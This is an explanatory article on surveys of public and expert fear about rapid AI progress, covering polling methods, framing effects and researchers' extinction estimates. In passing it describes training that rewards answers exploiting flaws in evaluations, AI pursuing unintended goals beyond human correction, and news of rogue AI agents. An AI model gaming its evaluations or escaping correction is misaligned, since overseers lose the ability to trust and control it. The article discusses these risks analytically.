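# Why the public and experts fear rapid AI progress

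## What counts as a reason to fear AI progress

Fear of rapid AI progress is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving faster than people can make it safe or adjust to it. The worry is common among the public and, in some forms, among the researchers who build AI. In February 2026, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). People who say AI is advancing too quickly may have very different worries, from fake videos before an election to machines that nobody can switch off, and some may not feel frightened at all.

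### How current AI systems work

Most of these worries concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program, answer questions and produce images, whereas older software did one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers give the network examples instead of writing rules into it, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little less wrong.

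The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. A language model learns, roughly, to predict the next word of a text that a person wrote. This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model a broad stock of facts, styles and arguments, along with whatever else was in the text. Developers filter out some harmful material, but no team could read the whole collection.

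After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not very useful as an assistant, so developers refine it in a second stage called post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether the result is correct instead. Either way, training rewards any answer that passes the evaluation, including one that exploits a flaw in it. Because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions, developers can look at every weight and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

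An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. An agent may act on a bad decision, for example by sending money, before anyone notices, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

### Four things that go by the name of fear

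"Fear of AI" can mean a feeling, such as dread, or the level of worry people report in a survey, which is neither a diagnosis of anxiety nor a forecast. It can also mean an estimate of how likely some harm is, or a judgement about which problem deserves the most attention, money or legislation.

Suppose a survey respondent named Ruth says there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. When asked what worries her most about AI, she says fake news, and she feels calm overall. If asked which AI problem the government should spend most on, she might well say extinction, because a 5% chance of everybody dying seems worse to her than a great deal of fake news. Her answers are consistent, because she sees fake news every week, thinks extinction is unlikely but would kill everyone, and is calm as much by temperament as because of her beliefs. Depending on the question, a pollster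 could truthfully count her as seeing a real risk of extinction, as mainly fearing misinformation, or as unworried.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates these results, because a voter who ranks other issues higher may still care about AI. The two questions measured how likely voters thought extinction was and how high a priority they gave AI, not how they felt about it.

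Polls from 2023 show a similar gap between the risk people estimate and how much they worry. In Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was around 1%. Many answers were near zero, but enough people gave high estimates to raise the average. Quoting only one of these figures can make the public look terrified or indifferent. Despite these estimates, an estimated 68% of adults would say they worry at most a little about AI's effects in their daily lives.

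Part of the explanation may be that people worry on behalf of others, so they can sincerely report serious concern about the country without feeling troubled in their own daily lives. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 US participants in October 2025 about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. Of these, 55% expressed high concern about the effects on society and 35% about the effects on their own lives. While 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

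### Causes of fear and reasons for it

The question "Why do people fear AI?" can be about the causes of the fear, such as people's temperament, news diet or circumstances. It can also be about their reasons, meaning what they say justifies the fear and whether it does.

Suppose Ruth named fake news because she had watched a programme the night before about deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings of real people. The programme caused her answer, but her reason might be that deepfakes have become cheap to make and hard to spot. The cause and the reason have to be tested separately. A psychologist could test the cause by varying what people watch and seeing whether their answers change. Testing the reason means measuring what deepfakes cost to make and whether viewers can tell them from genuine footage.

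Much survey evidence shows only what causes people to fear AI, not whether they have good reason to. Travis M. tested whether twelve traits, including age, income, politics and knowledge of AI, predicted a person's overall level of concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a statistically significant difference of any size, and all the traits together accounted for just 8% of the variation in concern. Even a much stronger link with spirituality could not show whether deepfakes will damage elections, since it would be consistent with spiritual people worrying too much or with everyone else worrying too little.

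Explaining a fear does not refute it. Someone may believe AI is dangerous only because of science fiction, but that does not show that the arguments for the belief are wrong. Likewise, a sound argument that AI is dangerous does not show that the public is afraid because of that argument. The causes of fear do matter when some people treat the number of frightened people as evidence of danger. A fear that would have arisen whether or not AI was dangerous is little evidence that it is.

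Some beliefs both cause a fear and are reasons for it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, about half of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of aligning AI with human aims as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The belief that AGI is coming may well cause this worry, but it is also a premise in the argument for it, so it has to be judged on whether it is true.

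### Five accounts of the danger

The reasons that people give fall into five accounts, according to where the harm starts.

- It may start in what AI copies from people: systems learn prejudice, error or bad conduct from human examples and repeat it more strongly or more widely (amplification of human flaws).
- It may start in the system's own conduct: AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended (misalignment), and people can no longer correct, stop or direct it (loss of control).
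- It may start with users and owners, who deliberately harm others with AI (misuse) or gain far more power over everyone else through it (concentration of power).
- It may start in ordinary use by everyone, which can damage work, incomes, trust, skills or relationships without anybody meaning harm (social disruption).
- It may start in the speed of change, when AI outruns testing, law and habit, partly because competitors push one another to go faster than each would choose if the others held back (race dynamics).

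All five appear when researchers answer in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues asked each respondent what one thing worried them most about AI. One wrote of "propagated bias, discrimination, and deepening inequality", and another of "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Others named "Large-scale political manipulation", "Massive unemployment" and "The speed at which the industry is growing".

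The accounts classify harms by origin, so the same harm can fall under several of them. A false story may spread because a chatbot repeats an error from its training text, because a government has ordered a propaganda campaign, or because people have grown used to passing on machine-written text that nobody checked. The remedy depends on the cause, so cleaner training data will not stop a propaganda campaign.

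The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the subject differently, into three categories: malicious use; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, which come from wide deployment and include effects on jobs. It has no separate category for speed, though it notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. That choice has some merit, because fast progress does not injure anyone by itself, but is a reason to expect the harms in the other four accounts to be larger, or to arrive before anyone is ready for them.

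### How to read a survey of AI fears

Much of the evidence about who fears what comes from surveys, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is typical. In June 2026, Pew asked US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 9% said more excited than concerned, 52% said more concerned than excited, and 37% said equally both. The answers show which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is, so someone mildly concerned and not at all excited is counted in the same 52% as someone who is terrified.

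Pew uses a probability sample, which means it picks people at random, in this case from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population (Pew Research Center, 2026). In an opt-in survey, people volunteer, for instance through a website that pays them. Opt-in polls may have errors twice as large on average, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Travis M.'s 403 participants came from an online recruitment platform, so their answers are a better guide to how worries relate to each other than to what share of Americans holds each one.

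The margin of error is the range around a result within which the true figure probably lies, given that the pollster asked a sample and not everyone. ABC News gives the standard formula for a sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

For Pew's 3,488 respondents, this margin of error comes to 1.7 percentage points. Pew reports 1.8, because statistical adjustments to the sample add a little uncertainty. The share of people more concerned than excited was 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. If both surveys had a margin of 1.8 points, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 2.5 points, so the difference is not evidence that concern rose. The jump from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 is far too big to be due to chance. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.7 points for the 569 respondents under 30.

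The margin-of-error formula covers only the chance involved in who gets sampled. It leaves out the errors that arise when people misread questions or decline to answer. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, which compares 10,443 US election polls with the certified results, puts the real uncertainty at about double the reported margin. Polls about AI have no such results to be checked against. Still, an error of four or five points rarely matters when judging whether a worry is widespread or rare.

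The response rate, the share of invited people who take part, can be a poor guide to how well a sample represents a population. Of the panel members whom Pew invited in June 2026, 86% answered. But only 12% of households had responded to the original recruitment, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. Pew then weights the answers, counting some people's more and others' less, so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party and many other characteristics. O'Donovan and colleagues report a higher rate, 7.6%, but their sample is harder to generalise from. No list of all AI researchers exists, so they had no known population to match their sample to, and they call it a convenience sample. Their respondents also chose to answer a survey about AI in particular,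 which people with strong views on AI may be more likely to do.

Survey answers, including experts' answers about AI, also depend on how the question is worded, which researchers call a framing effect. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned possible thousands of US casualties. Giving people a list of answers to choose from also affects the results. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to them, but only 35% named it when asked to answer in their own words. Of the answers people gave in their own words, 43% were not on the list.

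Open-ended questions don't limit people to a list, but researchers must then judge how to sort the replies. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted theirs into 51 categories, with "existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" as separate ones, so the share for any single worry depends partly on how they defined the categories. When researchers could name one thing, 3% named existential risk. That figure doesn't show what probability the other 97% would give it. Ruth, who sees a 5% chance of extinction, would be among the 97%.

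## What the public says it fears

Since wording and format change survey answers so much, the best guide to whether worry is growing is a question that one pollster repeats unchanged. Pew Research Center has put its question about excitement and concern to Americans since 2021, swapping the "more excited" and "more concerned" options at random so that neither gains from always coming first. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned than excited, by age:

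| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The whole 15-point rise had happened by the summer of 2023, nearly all of it in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The national figure has barely changed since, but only because two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Among the under-30s, it rose eight points in the last year alone, a change that chance would not easily produce, even with the wide margin of error for so small a group. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25%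 in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so someone who enjoys ChatGPT but dreads what may exist in 2050 has no obvious answer. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in February for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or something from science fiction. The series is a good record of how people feel about the AI around them, but it is weak evidence of how many fear a catastrophe.

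Other pollsters found different trends. Gallup found Americans growing more favourable towards AI for two years, but then the share who thought it does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025, while Pew's figure hardly moved over roughly the same period.

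These results can all be right. Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the series would miss it if people who were already worried became more worried. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) shows some sign of this. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Some reported rises in concern about AI are too small to mean much. The "new high" in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) refers to the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society, which rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points.

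The percentage of Americans who count as concerned about AI depends on how the question is asked. In March 2026, 80% told Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers that they were very or somewhat concerned. About a week later, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked, and 47% ticked "concerned". Quinnipiac's total includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and some mildly worried people might have preferred other words on YouGov's list, such as "cautious" (ticked by 54%) or "skeptical" (38%). The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned are probably closer to what most people mean by afraid.

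All these pollsters questioned people in the United States, so their results are no guide to what people fear in, say, India or Italy.

### Rogue AI or people with bad intentions

The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed adults in September 2026, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents. Its second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of all adults, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned, and 11% not concerned at all.

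The 73% may include people who think disaster is unlikely. Quinnipiac's question used the words "could potentially," and a person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it. In the poll of registered voters that Jain reported from a few months earlier, only 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Quinnipiac's question also didn't specify how AI would threaten survival, so the 73% could include both people who picture terrorists designing a virus with a chatbot's help and people who picture machines that nobody can switch off.

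Asked in the same poll which of those two fears concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, because CBS counted everyone who has this worry, while Quinnipiac counted only those who worry about it more than about people misusing AI. Someone who fears both, but fears misuse slightly more, would be in both the CBS majority and Quinnipiac's 52%.

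Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The question doesn't support the "much", because it measures how many people lean each way, not how strongly. The result would be the same if everyone in the 52% had only a slight preference.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that asked what people want from government on AI. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many thought so of protecting workers. Such figures tend to run high because people can call several goals important without choosing between them. But only about half thought promoting innovation that important,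 and slightly fewer thought so of competing with China, which suggests that people weren't simply approving of every goal.

### Sixteen worries compared

Those polls each covered only one or two dangers, so they can't show how each danger compares with all the others. In an October 2025 study, which Travis M. wrote up for the website Clearer Thinking, 403 people each rated the same sixteen concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw the concerns one at a time, in random order.

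Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first. Scams and the manipulation of individuals came second, and the use of AI for authoritarian control came third. Job loss was fourth, followed by the concentration of power, autonomous weapons, the growing handover of decisions to AI, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality and secret use of AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, was only thirteenth. Low-quality AI content and relationships with AI came next, and the possibility that AI systems might suffer came last.

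Much of this order is uncertain, because many neighbouring concerns scored so close together that another sample could easily have swapped them. But the top three scored clearly above everything from fifth place down, and AI suffering scored clearly below everything else. Travis M. suggests that people may think AI suffering is unlikely, or may not think it would matter.

All three leading worries are about people using AI against other people, which fits the 52% to 33% split in Quinnipiac's poll. Superintelligence ranked low but still averaged above 2, the point on the scale marked "somewhat concerned", as did every other concern except AI suffering.

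The ranking may partly reflect how the study described each concern. It defined misinformation as though the damage, "undermining public trust and democratic processes", were already happening. It defined superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario" with "potentially" harmful results. A participant who knew little about either would have reason to rate misinformation higher. Repeating the study with both concerns described as equally certain would show how much the wording matters.

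The study tested whether adding detail changes how much concern people report. About half the participants saw only the short definitions, while the rest also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-step scale among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that adding detail is unlikely to skew surveys of concern about AI much. That seems fair for large effects, but with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small one. It also couldn't measure the effect of word choice in the short definitions, because both groups read the same ones.

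### One general worry or many separate ones

People who rated one of the sixteen concerns highly tended to rate the others highly too. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.48, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many different answers. One factor dominated, accounting for about half of the variation in people's answers.

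Travis M. treats the correlations and the factor analysis as two pieces of evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI, but they are close to being one piece of evidence. If every pair among *n* questions had the same correlation *r*, the largest component in the simplest version of this analysis would account for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

With 16 questions and an average correlation of 0.48, that comes to 51%. The size of the dominant factor was therefore fairly predictable from the average correlation, without the second analysis.

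It is unclear why the ratings rise and fall together. People may have a general unease about AI that raises their worry about each danger. But some people also give high ratings to nearly anything, so sixteen ratings made on the same scale in one sitting would show this pattern even if people saw no connection between the dangers. Asking the same participants how concerned they were about burglary or road accidents would help tell the two explanations apart.

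On either explanation, a pollster who names almost any AI danger will find many people concerned about it. This probably explains part of Quinnipiac's 73%. In March, 38% of adults were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned about human survival. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if many people answer questions about a particular AI danger based on their feelings about AI as a whole. The other half of the variance in the Clearer Thinking study could reflect distinctions between dangers, and the clear gap between misinformation and AI suffering shows that people do make them.

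Besides relying on volunteers, the study covered only sixteen concerns, which its authors chose after searching the internet for worries that people had expressed. Its ranking could therefore leave out a widespread worry. Travis M. notes that the list omitted data centres' effects on local communities, AI's use of energy and water, children's access to inappropriate content, and the risk of an AI investment bubble bursting. It also has no separate entry for ordinary loss of privacy, for chatbots' wrong answers, or for people losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

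### What people name without a list

Open-ended questions avoid that problem. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) asked 1,741 voters in February 2026 to say in their own words how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or related economic harm, by far the most common theme. Misinformation came second. One man over 65 expected AI to "make everything visual less likely to be trustworthy".

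The third theme was the decline of human skills and critical thinking. A young man predicted "a more dependent, less problem solving society". Dozens of people, disproportionately younger women, brought up water, energy or data centres. One of them wrote, "I don't want to have to fight for water in five years." The Clearer Thinking list included neither lost skills nor the environment.

Misinformation ranks high by both methods, so the list alone probably does not explain its place. Jobs came fourth when people rated a list but first when they chose their own subject. Scams and authoritarian control, second and third on the list, are not among Change Research's main themes. The most likely reason is that people can rate a danger as serious without thinking of it unprompted. A person may find AI surveillance by a dictatorship extremely concerning when asked about it but never bring it up,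 while a truck driver or a copywriter readily thinks of losing work.

Human extinction is also missing from the main themes, although 73% were concerned about human survival when Quinnipiac asked seven months later. Prompting people about extinction may have raised that number, but other differences between the polls could also explain the gap. Change Research asked about the next five years, so someone who expected disaster in thirty had no reason to mention it. Its question was also about change in general, so hopeful answers about medicine counted as much as fearful ones. And it asked in February, before September's alarming news. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that extinction was most Americans' first worry about AI in early 2026.

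Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of the Americans surveyed in August 2025 did not trust AI to be safe. The main reason they gave in their own words was that it produces inaccurate information. Many of the public seem to use "unsafe" to mean that AI gets things wrong, while AI researchers often use it for a system that might deceive its developers or help to build a weapon.

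Few people mention privacy in the open-ended answers, but it ranks first when pollsters ask about it directly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a probability sample, in two rounds of interviews, what effect AI would have on thirteen areas of life over ten years. For personal privacy and data security, 69% expected a negative effect, compared with 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs and 51% for the accuracy of news and information online. Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one. Similarly, in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

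This may mean that people expect to lose privacy but don't dread it much. Annenberg asked what respondents thought would happen, and a person can be certain that companies will collect more data but care more about a less likely harm. So the Annenberg and Change Research rankings don't measure fear in quite the same sense as the Clearer Thinking ranking. Misinformation and lost jobs are near the top of all three, so they are the safest answers to what Americans fear from AI.

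### Worry for society and for oneself

Travis M. found that a small group of volunteers worried more for society than for themselves, and Pew's random sample of 5,119 adults shows the same tendency. Gottfried and colleagues report that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. Only 16% expected a positive impact on society, compared with 23% who expected one on themselves.

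Many people seem to worry less about AI for themselves than for others because they don't think it has affected them yet. When Fox News asked voters whether AI mainly helps or hurts "people's daily lives", 38% said it hurts and 33% said it helps. For their own lives, both figures were lower, at 30% and 26%, because 43% said AI made no difference to them. Pew's figures could also suggest that people think they will do better than everyone else, but the Fox News results favour the simpler explanation. If it is right, people's personal worry may grow as they use AI more or encounter it more often at work, whereas a belief that they will do better than others might persist.

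People who use AI a lot have a better opinion of it overall. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But heavy users were about as pessimistic as non-users about privacy (69% and 68%) and jobs (57% and 58%), so using AI doesn't seem to reassure people on those two points. The overall difference may also arise because people who dislike AI avoid using it.

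People who say they know more about AI also don't seem less worried about it. Self-reported knowledge did not predict concern in the Clearer Thinking study. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, so these results don't show that experts are more worried than everyone else.

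### Differences by age and party

Which age group looks most afraid depends on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Americans aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 59%. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Part of the explanation is that few older people are excited about AI, so even mild concern puts them in the "more concerned" group. Only 4% of those aged 65 and over told Pew they were more excited than concerned.

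Politics did not predict overall concern in the Clearer Thinking study either, so Travis M. concluded that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. But polls from 2026 show a clear partisan gap. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In a September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

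The Clearer Thinking sample may have been too small or too unrepresentative to pick up such a gap. The gap may also be new. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. If Democrats have lost trust in AI since then, a study from October 2025 may have surveyed the two parties when their views were about the same. Even now, the parties differ mostly in how strongly they are concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned, including those who were "somewhat concerned".

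### How stable the answers are

These percentages would mean little if people made up their answers on the spot. Annenberg tested this by interviewing 1,241 of the same adults twice, first in February and March 2026 and then in June and July. Their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation for how often they used AI, a factual question, was barely higher at 0.66. Most people therefore seem to have a real and fairly settled attitude to AI, even if the exact option they choose varies between interviews.

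The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in the first round, in winter, and 39% in the second, in summer, a difference that chance could explain. Over the same four months, many people formed or changed their opinion of new data centres in their own area, and opposition rose from 49% to 61%.

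## What experts say they fear

Two large surveys of AI researchers produced results that seem to conflict but can both be right. In the first, half of the respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In the second, run by O'Donovan and colleagues, about one in thirty named that danger as their main worry. The first survey led to headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and O'Donovan and colleagues present theirs as a corrective to the attention such long-term dangers receive. The reasons the results differ also help explain why newer surveys of experts have produced figures from 0.08% to 70%.

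### A probability and a main worry

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts emailed every author it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. AI Impacts asked a randomly chosen 1,321 of these participants how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

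In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers for their one main worry, rather than a probability, and received 3,718 written answers. The first report, *Visions, values, voices*, by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, came out in March 2025, and the full table of worries followed a year later. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Another 9.9% fell under "misuse", which the team defines as incorrect or inappropriate use, so it includes carelessness as well as deliberate harm.

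Like Ruth, the imaginary survey respondent, a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. The AI Impacts survey provides good evidence that many do. It asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion followed (79%), then dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). Misinformation and harmful uses of AI therefore ranked near the top when AI Impacts asked about concern, as they did at UCL, which suggests that most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the questions asked.

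The UCL result shows that few researchers worry most about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but that doesn't follow from the result, because someone can expect superintelligence and still worry most about which company will own it. About half the respondents believe AGI is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with seeing AI as just another technology.

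### How sorting the answers changes the share

The published table makes it possible to check how much the 3.4% depends on the UCL team's categories. Several other categories contain answers that a different team might have counted as fear of uncontrolled or very powerful AI: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding them all to existential risk gives

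$$3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0\%$$

This sum is a maximum, because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories. A researcher who wrote that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone might be counted three times. In the paper, for example, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but just under 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the five categories above overlapped completely, the combined share would be 4.0%.

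Even if the categories didn't overlap, 12% would be a generous count. The paper's sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI," which doesn't express fear. The sample for "alignment and control" is about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests, and the person who wrote it could have meant anything from bank loans to nuclear weapons.

A critic of the UCL coding who combines the categories about what AI might do by itself should also combine those about what people might do with it. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation and fraud add up to as much as 32.1%. The critic could triple the share of researchers who mainly fear what AI might do by itself, and far more would still mainly fear what people will do with it. Americans gave a similar answer when Quinnipiac asked them to choose between those two fears.

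Some researchers worry most about how other people react to AI. The public's misunderstanding of AI accounted for 5.4% of the UCL answers and hype for 5.1%, each more than existential risk. Among researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who do. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Still, 70% of participants in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

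### The dispute over the extinction question

Several researchers objected to how AI Impacts asked about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

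The survey included four questions about outcomes of this kind, which makes it possible to check some of these complaints:

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Number asked | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
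| The same outcome, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Only the last question asks people to assume that such machines will exist. Dietterich is right that not every researcher accepts this assumption, but it can't explain the 5%, because the first and third questions have the same median without it.

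The second row is harder to defend. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Yet the mean is 3.2 points higher than in the first row. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one of the first three questions, but AI Impacts had assigned people to the questions at random, so the groups should have given similar answers. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, which gives the difference between the two means a standard error of

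$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2$$

A gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times that, so it is probably not due to chance. The 2022 survey had a similar gap. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine and so more believable. This also counts against van Erven's objection, because it suggests that a question describing how extinction would happen might have produced higher estimates.

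Other framing effects in the survey were much larger. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Those asked the same question about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ by about seventy years, though they note that only the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The 50% date for tasks was also 17 years away for researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away for those who were given a year and asked for a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented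 weaknesses of expert surveys.

In 2023, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. One group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The other group's estimates were nearly a million times higher. Perhaps many researchers who wrote "5%" meant only "very unlikely".

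Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it's unlikely that they all meant something tiny. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI had probably come across other small risks, yet their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. These are good reasons to think that the respondents meant what they wrote, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. Grace agrees that the figures are rough and should prompt more careful study.

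She makes a more modest case for asking the question at all. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true. The survey shows that it isn't, and would still show this if the real median were 2%.

Grace also points out a weakness that the headlines left out. The first three questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% belongs to each. Some respondents may have pictured a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, rather than one in which everyone dies. Based on participants' written comments, Grace thinks literal extinction may be the smaller part.

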